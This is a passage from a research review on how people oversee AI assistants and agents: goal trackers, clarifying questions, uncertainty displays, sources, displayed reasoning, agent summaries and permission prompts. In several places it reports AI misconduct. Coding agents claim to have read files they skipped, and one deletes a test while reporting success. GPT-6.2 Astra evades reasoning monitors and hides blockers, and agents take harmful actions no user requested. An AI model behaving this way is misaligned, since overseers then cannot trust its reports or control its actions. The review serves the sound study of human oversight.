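Programmers also keep permanent instructions for their agents, such as the rules files in the code editor Cursor and the CLAUDE.md files that Anthropic's Claude Code reads. Vaithilingam and colleagues call all such documents *intent specifications*. These specifications save users from repeating themselves and let them inspect assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden in the system.

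These records can go out of date. Suppose the school's agent has a note from last year that all the pupils live in the state, and the teacher then adds that eight exchange students have joined the class. If nobody updates the old note, it could lead the agent to make the same mistake again. To find the conflict, the software must connect the exchange students with residency, although the two notes share no important words. Vaithilingam and colleagues say that detecting conflicts often takes several such steps of reasoning, which ordinary retrieval systems handle badly.

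The tool Semantic Commit links related ideas in a document and uses a language model to look for contradictions. When the user adds something, the tool highlights entries that may conflict with it and can suggest new wording. Twelve people used Semantic Commit and ChatGPT's Canvas editor to update game designs and lists of facts that an assistant had stored about a user. Half of them first had Semantic Commit mark the conflicts without changing anything, then resolved them one at a time, even though it could have revised the whole document at once. Participants appeared more engaged with Semantic Commit than with Canvas but did not report a significantly higher workload.

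Vaithilingam and colleagues conclude that coding tools should let users see what a change will affect before an AI system rewrites anything. This is sensible and gives people a specific reason to reread old instructions. But software can only find conflicts between recorded statements. If the teacher never mentions the exchange students, the software will find no conflict with last year's note.

### Tracking goals through a conversation

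Long conversations create a similar problem, because users can lose track of which requests the model has met. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a goal tracker to a chatbot. The tracker extracts the user's goals from their messages, combines those that overlap, and uses a language model to assess whether each reply confirms, contradicts or ignores them. Colored symbols show the results, and users can click a symbol to see an explanation with examples from the text.

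Twenty people used a chatbot to write an article for two imaginary bosses, whose six goals partly conflicted. For instance, one wanted rich imagery and the other preferred facts to figurative language. Ten people had the full tracker, while the others saw the same list of goals without the verdicts.

People with the tracker reported less mental demand than people without it (2.7 compared with 3.9 out of 5). They also adjusted their prompts more often, while the others tended to repeat the same request when the model got stuck. When people went back over their judgements after finishing the article, those with the tracker spent longer reviewing the conversation (30 seconds per question compared with 17).

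People who could see the tracker's verdicts were also more convinced that the replies met the goals, with an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for those who could not. But by the tracker's count, the replies met an average of 3.7 of the six goals for people who could see its verdicts and 3.8 for those who could not. The tracker is an imperfect judge and nobody else scored the articles, so the people who used it may have written better ones, though the results include no evidence of this.

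The verdicts may have influenced what people believed about the text. Participants who could see them agreed with them more often, and were more confident when they agreed. One changed a "no" to a "yes" after reading the tracker's evidence, which may have been a fair correction or misplaced trust. Others argued with the tracker, and one described "fighting the LLM for what I wanted". Participants rated the verdicts' accuracy at an average of only 2.9 out of 5.

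## Does specifying a task carefully make people check the result less?

Forms, clarifying questions and plans are meant to get more of what the user wants into the specification. They may also make the user feel that the details are settled and so read the result less closely, even if the request itself is better.

The most direct test of this trade-off is an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which 90 people answered two questions before each recommendation and another 90 answered none. Each participant dealt with three everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or planning a night in New York. An on-screen brief listed the constraints, and participants sent a prewritten request containing all of them. The questions covered only preferences, such as whether someone would rather stay on a quiet street or a lively central one, so both groups stated their constraints equally fully.

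Every answer was about 200 words long, with a paragraph on each of three parts of the decision. Of each participant's three answers, one met all the constraints and the other two broke one each.

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing an answer, compared with 80.7 seconds for people who hadn't. They chose to use 60% of the answers unchanged, compared with 46% for the others. For faulty answers alone, the rates were 52% and 39%. They also felt less need to double-check, rating it 5.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.7. They reviewed correct answers faster too (53.3 seconds compared with 75.5), so the others didn't take longer only because they were dealing with errors they had found.

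### Errors in the parts people were asked about

Each decision had three parts, and the two questions covered two of them. One faulty answer had its error in one of those two parts, and the other had its error in the third.

In the New York scenario, the hotel room had to cost less than $360, including mandatory fees. A participant who preferred somewhere quiet might receive a recommendation for a hotel on a quiet side street at $339, plus a mandatory fee of $45. That recommendation matches the preference but exceeds the budget by $24.

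| Share of faulty answers | No questions | Questions, error in a part they didn't cover | Questions, error in a part they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the violation in a written request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Later reported noticing it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

Among people who answered questions, the differences between the last two columns are statistically significant, except in how many people later said they noticed the error. Each planted error appeared equally often in both positions, so the differences can't be due to some errors being harder to spot.

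The first two columns are very similar. When the error was in a part that the questions hadn't covered, people who had answered questions were about as likely to accept the error, and about as likely to name it, as people who had answered none, even though they read faster. Faster reading alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the missed errors.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that people consider part of a task settled once they have discussed it and can see their choice in the answer. But the answer can still be wrong in another way, as when a hotel is on a quiet street but too expensive. If the agent in the aquarium example had asked whether the teacher wanted timed or flexible tickets, it might have replied with "50 flexible child tickets, resident rate". The teacher would recognize "flexible" and might not think about "resident".

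### Missing errors or objecting less?

People also accepted correct answers more often (76%, up from 61%). They may therefore have become more inclined to accept any answer, without becoming worse at telling good answers from bad.

*Signal detection theory* separates these possibilities. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, apply it to AI advice. Let *H* be the share of faulty answers that people object to and *F* the share of correct answers that they object to. *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart is

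*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*),

and the threshold for objecting is

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

The acceptance rates for the group that answered no questions give an *H* of 0.61 and an *F* of 0.39, so *d′* is 0.56 and *c* is 0. For the group that answered questions, *H* is 0.48 and *F* is 0.24, so *d′* is 0.66 and *c* is 0.38. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that people who answered questions were about as good at telling the answers apart as those who didn't, but needed more reason to object.

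Benk and Miller found a comparable shift in an experiment where 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. When an AI recommended an answer, people needed less evidence to say the theme was there, but they weren't significantly better or worse than people without AI at telling whether it was. An interface that helped people explore the evidence without recommending an answer didn't significantly change how much evidence they needed.

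The calculation for Zheng's experiment counts every request for a change as an objection, but many requests reflected taste. Someone could ask for a different restaurant because they disliked the suggested lunch, without noticing that the hotel was overpriced. Requests based on preference fell from 19% of the AI's answers to 11% when people had answered questions, presumably because the AI's answers suited them better. This drop accounts for part of the rise in acceptance, including acceptance of faulty answers.

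The groups differed less in how they handled the error itself. People who answered questions left 66% of the faulty paragraphs unchanged, compared with 57% for the others, and named the violation in 30% of faulty answers, compared with 38%. Neither difference was significant, but a study with 90 people in each group could easily miss an effect of that size. The evidence that questions draw scrutiny away from the parts they cover is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people miss more errors overall.

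### Being asked or getting a personalized answer?

People who answered questions also received responses that followed their preferences. For the other group, the software chose between the same options at random. The experiment therefore can't show whether people relaxed because they had been asked questions or because the response suited them.

A study could separate these causes with four groups, varying independently whether the system asks questions and whether it personalizes the answer. The system could personalize without asking by using preferences from a questionnaire people completed weeks earlier, and ask without personalizing by giving an answer that suited either preference equally well. If people accepted more errors whenever the system had asked, the cause would be the asking, and if they accepted more whenever the answer was personalized, it would be the personalization.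 A fifth group could read the questions without answering them, to test whether familiarity with the options was enough to make people read faster.

The group that answered no questions could also have provided a simpler test. Many of its randomly chosen options must have matched what participants wanted by chance. Asking participants afterwards which options they preferred would show whether they missed more errors in the paragraphs that matched their preferences, though what they had just read might influence their answers.

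Older research on recommendation systems suggests that asking people about their preferences can itself persuade them. *Consumer Responses to Preference Elicitation Processes in Destination Recommendation Systems* (Gretzel, 2004) reports a study in which 401 people used a system that recommended spring break destinations. The form of the system's questions, and to some extent their number, had small but significant effects on how people judged the recommendation, while the content of the questions made little difference. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey of search research, describes a study in which clarifying a spoken query improved people's experience even when it didn't improve the system's performance.

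People feel better understood by a system that asks questions. Participants in Zheng's experiment rated the assistant's understanding of their requirements and preferences 5.4 out of 7 if it had asked questions and 4.9 if it hadn't. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots and were more satisfied with how well the one that asked questions understood their goals. The health study didn't test whether people noticed errors, so it supports only part of the explanation.

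The evidence on personalization is mixed. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. It made the same arguments to everyone, but for half the participants it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, so the analogies made no detectable difference to decisions.

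That assistant personalized only its explanations, whereas Zheng's changed its recommendations. Yazan and colleagues cite another study in which matching explanations to their own criteria led people to agree with AI advice more often in two of three tasks. Personalized content could still account for much of Zheng's result.

### When checking less is reasonable

If an assistant that asks questions gives better answers, its users have less reason to check them. In the experiment, the answers from the assistant that asked questions did fit people's preferences better, but both groups received the same number of constraint violations. Participants had no way of knowing the number was the same, and may have reasonably assumed that an assistant that asks good questions does a better job, as is usually true of people.

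Whether the shift in acceptance helps depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Let *f* be the share of answers that are faulty, *L* the loss from accepting a faulty one, and *R* the cost of questioning a correct one for no reason. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so the shift saves more than it costs when

(1 − *f*) × 0.15 × *R* > *f* × 0.13 × *L*.

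People benefit as long as fewer than about 10% of answers are faulty if accepting a faulty answer is ten times as bad as questioning a correct one, or fewer than about 54% if the two mistakes are equally bad. In the experiment, two-thirds of the answers were faulty, far more than people would tolerate from a real assistant. The calculation assumes that acceptance would shift by the same amount when errors are rare, which nobody has tested.

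Even with an accurate assistant, people would be checking less for mistakes that their instructions don't prevent. If someone asks for a quiet hotel, the assistant is less likely to choose a noisy one, but no less likely to overlook a fee. Ratings of general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that people were reacting to these particular answers rather than trusting the assistant more overall.

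### Directing Claude more and questioning it less

Usage data show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a model to classify 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January by whether they contained any of 11 behaviors, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an *artifact*, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

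| Behavior by the user | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several messages | +9.7 |
| Noted missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

Users specified more and questioned less when they asked the AI to make something, but these figures don't show that specifying more caused them to question less. The kind of task could affect both behaviors. Someone designing a web page has a lot to say about format and few facts to check, while someone asking about a legal problem may have little to say about format and many facts to check. Anthropic doesn't report whether, among people making similar artifacts, those who clarified their goals more also questioned the result less. That comparison would be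 more informative, though it would still be a correlation.

The index also doesn't count checking that people do outside the conversation. A programmer can run code to test it, and someone writing a report can send it to a colleague. If the code works, the programmer may have no reason to write anything more. If it fails, they might paste in the error message, which could count as refining the work even though they found the fault by checking. Artifacts are easier to test in these ways than an explanation in a chat, so the index probably underestimates checking most in conversations that produce artifacts, which are the ones where checking appears to fall.

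Anthropic suggests that polish may also contribute, because people may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. That would fit He and colleagues' finding that people trusted flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. Polish can't explain the result of Zheng's experiment, because both groups saw answers with the same layout and about the same length.

### Effort and careful users

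People may also be reluctant to find fault with something they have worked on. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) reports that people felt a short story was more their own when they had written a longer prompt for it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that this feeling was related more strongly to mental effort than to the number of words. *Persuasion in Recommender Systems* (Gretzel and Fesenmaier, 2006) found that the effort of answering a system's questions influenced how well people thought its recommendation fit them.

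None of this work measured whether people caught errors, and a sense of ownership could just as well make someone check more carefully. Effort is also an unlikely explanation for Zheng's result. Participants only had to choose between two options for each question, and they rated the extra effort 2.8 out of 7 on average.

Observational studies find that people who put more effort into their requests tend to check the results more. In Anthropic's data, users who refined their work over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, and four times as likely to note missing context. We would expect the opposite pattern if effort spent on the request generally made people careless about the result.

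Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had language models label about 27,000 public chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. In their main analysis, 64% of the conversations with the most skilled users contained a failure, compared with 24% for the least skilled. They called a failure invisible if the conversation seemed to end well when it hadn't, which was true of 22% of the most skilled users' failures and 86% of the least skilled users'. Some of this pattern follows from the definitions, because the models judged skill partly by whether users refined their requests and challenged the answers.

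A laboratory study gives firmer evidence because the researchers knew where the errors were. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used them to solve quizzes, summarize an article and plan a trip. People who adopted less of the false information tended to have read the task carefully at the start, while those who adopted more had often skipped that step and copied whole sections of the chatbot's text.

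These findings are compatible with Zheng's. Careful people probably put more effort into both writing the request and checking the result, so the two correlate across people. An interface that asks questions can still make the same person check less than they otherwise would. Only an experiment that assigns people to different interfaces can detect that effect, and of the studies here, only Zheng's both did this and planted errors.

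Zheng's study tested one way of specifying a task, in which the system decides what to ask and the user picks an option. People who work out their own requirements might judge the answer better, as Subramonyam and colleagues' theory implies. In a study by Fakhoury and colleagues, programmers who confirmed test cases did judge code better, but the tool had used their answers to discard conflicting programs. Zheng's participants still had to compare the recommendation with the constraints on their own.

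## Which ways of presenting an answer help people notice that it is wrong?

An answer can be wrong because it contradicts the facts, such as a recommendation that lists a hotel room at $339 when the hotel charges $379. It can also be wrong because it breaks one of the user's requirements, such as a recommendation that gets every price right but goes over the user's budget.

Readers need some evidence besides the claim itself to catch a factual error, such as their own knowledge, a source, or a contradiction elsewhere in the text. To notice that an answer breaks a requirement, they must have the requirement in mind as they read, and the answer must include the detail that breaks it. For example, a reader can see that a $339 price plus a $45 fee exceeds a $360 limit only if the answer mentions the fee.

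The aquarium tickets are a harder case, because the teacher had to notice the resident rate and connect it with where the children lived. If the agent had added that it was 99% sure of the price, that could have been true without helping the teacher.

Most experiments on displaying answers use factual questions, since researchers can look up the correct answer. Their results apply less directly to broken requirements.

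### Better judgement or just more caution?

A display can lead people to accept fewer wrong answers simply by making them suspicious of every answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Display | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 72 | 14 | 78 |
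| Warning on every answer | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| Warning mainly on wrong answers | 72 | 10 | 82 |

A decision is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Both warnings reduce the number of wrong answers accepted from 14 to 10, so a study that tested only wrong answers would show no difference between them. But the warning on every answer also makes people reject 16 more right answers. With that warning, people accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, compared with 90% and 70% with the plain display. The gap between the two rates is 20 percentage points in both cases, so the warning hasn't helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The targeted warning widens the gap to 40 points.

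The general warning stops people from accepting four wrong answers but leads them to reject 16 right ones, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one.

### Saying how sure the system is

The simplest warning is a phrase such as "I'm not sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it. These are some of the results:

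| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences mean little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is very large. People relied on the fairly neutral "I would answer it's" about two-thirds of the time, so they will usually accept answers from a model that never hedges.

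These figures show that hedging changes what people do, but not that it improves their judgement. Whether it does depends on when the model hedges. If "I'm not sure" appears as often before right answers as before wrong ones, it works like the general warning in the invented example. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments, some ways of communicating uncertainty helped people rely on AI appropriately and others didn't.

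Readers also can't tell from a hedge about the whole answer which part to check. After reading "I'm not sure about this total", the teacher might redo the multiplication, which was correct. Stating the residency assumption would direct the teacher to the one thing that was wrong.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Highlighting is more specific because it marks the words or numbers most likely to be wrong. The two main experiments are from 2023 and used much weaker models than people use now.

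In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used AI search to choose between two cars. They did more searches when the display signalled that the model had low confidence in certain measurements. The extra searches are useful only if the signal tends to appear on measurements that are wrong.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways of choosing which parts of AI-written code to highlight. Thirty programmers used an AI code-completion tool. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. One version highlighted the tokens with the lowest probability, another highlighted the tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would be most likely to edit, and a third highlighted nothing.

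In the paper, highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit led them to finish faster and make more targeted changes. The model's token probabilities alone weren't enough to guide the highlighting. A token can have a low probability just because there were several good ways to continue, such as naming a variable "total" or "sum", and a common mistake can have a high probability.

Predicted edits are also closer to what the user wants, because programmers change working code that does the wrong thing for them as well as code that doesn't work. Highlighting these edits can therefore, in principle, point to unmet requirements as well as errors. It would still tend to miss a requirement that is unusual or specific to one user, because a model can't easily predict an edit that few other people would make.

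Participants wanted the tool to explain its highlights and let them set how doubtful a token had to be before the tool highlighted it. If the threshold is too low, the tool will highlight so much of the code that the highlights serve only as a general warning.

### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues measured the separate effects of explanations and sources, both when an AI's answer was right and when it was wrong. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from an imaginary model called Theta, which was right half the time, and then gave their own. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

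| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The differences in the first two rows are negative because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

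Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. People found the explanations for wrong answers just as convincing as those for right answers, rating them 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7 on average as justifications. They wanted to ask a follow-up question about 28% of the time in both cases. This makes sense, because a fluent explanation from the same system isn't independent evidence that its answer is right.

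Sources were the only addition that increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people saw sources without an explanation, they wanted to ask a follow-up question after 47% of wrong answers and 34% of right ones, so they seem to have had some sense of which answers were doubtful. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the reduction.

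A rough calculation from these averages, using the signal detection measures applied earlier to Zheng's experiment, gives similar results. Sources alone raised *d′*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from −0.33 to 0.15, but hardly changed *c*, the threshold for objecting, which went from 0.61 to 0.55. Explanations alone raised *d′* only to −0.17 and raised *c* to 0.86, so people needed more reason to disagree.

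### Who opens the links?

Most participants in the experiment (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that included sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't open any, and 19.5% when there were no links.

Part of this difference may arise because people who click on sources are more careful anyway. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, yet people who opened one still agreed with the wrong answer 63% of the time. Those who clicked spent an average of 2.1 minutes on each question, about twice as long as those who didn't.

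Participants may also have treated sources as a sign of quality. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected some of Theta's answers for lacking sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". In a product that attaches links to every answer, people can't use missing links as a clue. Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or fake sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

The best display also depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, people were correct 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If the model were right 90% of the time, and people still agreed with right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the experiment, they would be correct 69.2% of the time with sources alone, 72.1% with explanations alone, and 74.2% with both, which would be the best display. Explanations alone overtake sources alone when the model is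 right about 75% of the time.

People who accepted every answer from that model would score 90%. So when the model is good, using their own judgement on obscure facts can make the outcome worse. Judgement can improve the outcome when it comes to requirements, because the user may have information about them that the model lacks. The teacher had no reason to doubt the aquarium's published price, but had access to the children's addresses.

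Sources don't protect people against answers to the wrong question either, as the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggested. A link to the aquarium's price list would confirm the resident price, so it would help the teacher only if they read the rest of the page.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers included evidence that the answer was wrong. When asked about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so Brazil has about half the continent's people.

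People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had an inconsistent explanation, compared with 83.3% of those that had a consistent one. A visible contradiction evidently helps people notice errors, but they still accepted most of the answers that were disproved by their own explanations. The contradictions arose naturally on three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the study can't show whether contradictions would also make people doubt right answers.

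Kim and colleagues suggest having software detect and highlight contradictions. Software could also help people check their requirements by showing each one beside the relevant detail from the answer, such as "Budget: $360. Total with fees: $384." The reader would no longer need to remember the budget or search for the fee. But this works only if the user has stated the requirement and the software finds the right detail. Such a display may also give people unwarranted confidence. People who saw the verdicts of a goal tracker built by Coscia and colleagues were more confident in the text, with no sign that the text was better.

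### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the answer, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Researchers call such steps *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation alongside the AI's recommendation. The experiment predates modern chatbots, but the finding is about how people treat advice, so it may be more likely to still hold than findings about what models can do.

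Explanations are a fairly weak standard of comparison, because they made people accept more wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The study also found that people tended to trust and like a design less when it helped them perform better, so a company that tests designs by asking users which they prefer might well reject the one that helps them most. People with a high *need for cognition*, the psychologists' term for enjoying demanding mental work, benefited more than others.

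Zheng's participants also had to do something before they saw an answer, yet they accepted more errors. Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's, but choosing a quiet street over a lively one gives a person no new way to judge whether the hotel is affordable. To help people check requirements, the system could ask them beforehand what would make them reject the result, but none of these experiments tried that.

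Getting people to reflect on their own thinking doesn't necessarily help them judge how well they are doing. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) randomized 704 people into five groups, including one with ordinary AI, one with feedback meant to make people reflect on their thinking, and one with no AI. The feedback reduced how much of the work people handed to the assistant, but it didn't significantly change how accurately they predicted their scores on a final test.

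On average, people underestimated their scores in every group for which the paper gives a mean. On a test with a maximum of six points, their estimates were too low by 0.93 points without AI, 0.53 with ordinary AI and 0.60 with the feedback. People's confidence in individual answers distinguished right from wrong better than chance, but the groups didn't differ significantly in that respect either. These measures concern people's judgement of their own answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people would judge an AI's.

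### Showing the model's reasoning

Many chatbots now display reasoning before or alongside an answer. This differs from the explanations that Kim and colleagues tested, which give reasons to believe an answer without necessarily describing how the model reached it. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them took its explanations as a reasonably faithful account of how it reached its answers. They found step-by-step solutions to math problems especially persuasive. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed that the explanations were faithful.

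A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, and when it doesn't, a reader can check every step and still miss the real cause of an error. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which biased features in a prompt changed the model's answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In other work the paper reviews, researchers altered early steps in the reasoning and the final answer stayed the same.

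Displayed reasoning could still help people find assumptions. The teacher's agent might have written "I'll use resident prices" in its reasoning and left it out of the final answer. But the teacher would have had to read the reasoning and recognize that the line mattered. Imteyaz and colleagues point to research suggesting that people sometimes skim a model's reasoning or rely on it instead of examining the result. Designers would need to know whether displayed reasoning helps people reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones, and none of this work tested that.

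Readers also cannot assume that a model will reveal a problem in its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on those models, notes that in some tests Astra was better than its predecessor at evading software that monitors written reasoning. Those tests concern misbehavior, not ordinary mistakes, but they are another reason not to treat the displayed text as a complete record of the model's reasoning.

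### The system's account of its own work

After a long task, an agent usually writes a summary of what it did. The user may read only this summary, so its accuracy matters as much as that of any source or highlight.

Imteyaz and colleagues measured how often the explanations given by tools that design app and web interfaces match the results. They gave 24 tasks to five tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Vercel's v0, and compared the 120 resulting interfaces with the tools' stated reasons for their designs. An explanation might include, for example, the claim that people could operate the tabs with a keyboard.

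About 25% of the stated design decisions were missing from the interface. For functional requirements, which concern how an interface behaves, the figure was 34%. These are probably the hardest to check, because a user has to operate the interface to find out, for example, whether the keyboard works. The study shows how often the accounts could mislead someone, but it didn't test whether people believed the claims.

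The tools also missed many needs that the prompts implied but didn't state. The prompts described the intended users and their situation without naming the design principles that followed. On average, the tools recognized about half of these principles, and four of the five tools implemented 6% or fewer of the functional principles. A confident rationale could make such gaps harder to notice, because it draws attention to the principles the tool did mention.

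Coding agents have a similar problem. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those, it didn't tell the user, and often claimed to have read everything. So roughly half of all the reports didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

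The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that overstated their work missed these defects almost twice as often as agents that opened every file. A user who reads "I reviewed all the files and found no other problems" therefore can't tell from that statement whether the files are clean or the agent skipped them.

Newer models aren't always better in this respect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. On most other alignment tests, the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

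If an agent doesn't mention an obstacle, even a reasonable workaround can become an error that the user can't see. If the aquarium's page for school groups failed to load, the agent might use the general price list. The teacher could easily approve that or offer to phone the aquarium, but only if the agent said what had happened.

Serious misreporting appears to be much less common in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. The benchmark's rate is much higher partly because it required agents to read every file and counted any undisclosed gap, while Zhang's figure includes only severe cases across many kinds of work.

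OpenAI's result suggests that instructions can make agents more forthcoming, but users would still have to rely on the agent's account of what it did. Software can fill in part of the report from its own logs. It could print "opened 41 of 60 files" beside the agent's summary, or list every test the agent deleted, whatever the agent wrote. But a log of actions wouldn't reveal the assumption about residency, because the agent opened the right page and copied a real price from it.

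## Do permission prompts and live activity views let people catch an agent going wrong?

A summary arrives after the agent has finished. Many agents also show their work as they go, and some stop for approval before doing anything with serious consequences. Both features give users a chance to step in before a mistake does harm, provided they recognize the mistake.

An *activity trace* is the displayed record of an agent's steps and visible reasoning. Magentic-UI, for example, lists its plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, next to a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. To catch an error, the user has to find the step that matters among many routine ones. The teacher would have to find the line about copying a ticket price, open its screenshot, and notice that the price was for state residents.

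A *permission prompt* is a request for the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. It appears automatically, so the user doesn't have to keep watching, but they can judge the action only from what the prompt shows. "Buy 56 tickets?" would look fine to the teacher, who has just asked for them.

Someone running several agents may see only a *status list*, which shows whether each agent is working, waiting or finished. This helps them find a stuck agent. But an agent that has made a wrong assumption looks the same in the list as one that hasn't, so the user would have to open its trace to find out.

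### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before most commands by default. In August 2026, Anthropic switched many of its subscribers to *auto mode*, in which a *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous, reviews commands in the user's place. To explain the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

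Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, but that figure alone isn't enough evidence. A perfectly careful person would also approve 97% if only 3% of the actions should be refused, and most prompts probably do concern safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans is also weak, because a plan contains many choices that a programmer might want to change, and rejecting it may just be a way of asking for another draft.

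Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

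| | Tester approved | Tester blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Auto mode allowed | 110 | 6 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to justify a change to it. The testers risked little because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but 910 people approved a command they should have refused, so a prompt doesn't guarantee that anyone has reviewed the action.

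Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so this gap could partly reflect differences in the work they were doing.

### Dangerous actions and unwanted ones

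The classifier's 89% detection rate applies to clearly dangerous commands. It did slightly worse in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, missing 17% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to clean something up, for example, may or may not authorize an irreversible deletion.

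Here too, the user's instructions are underspecified, so the classifier has to infer what the user meant, as the agent did. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action, and the company still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

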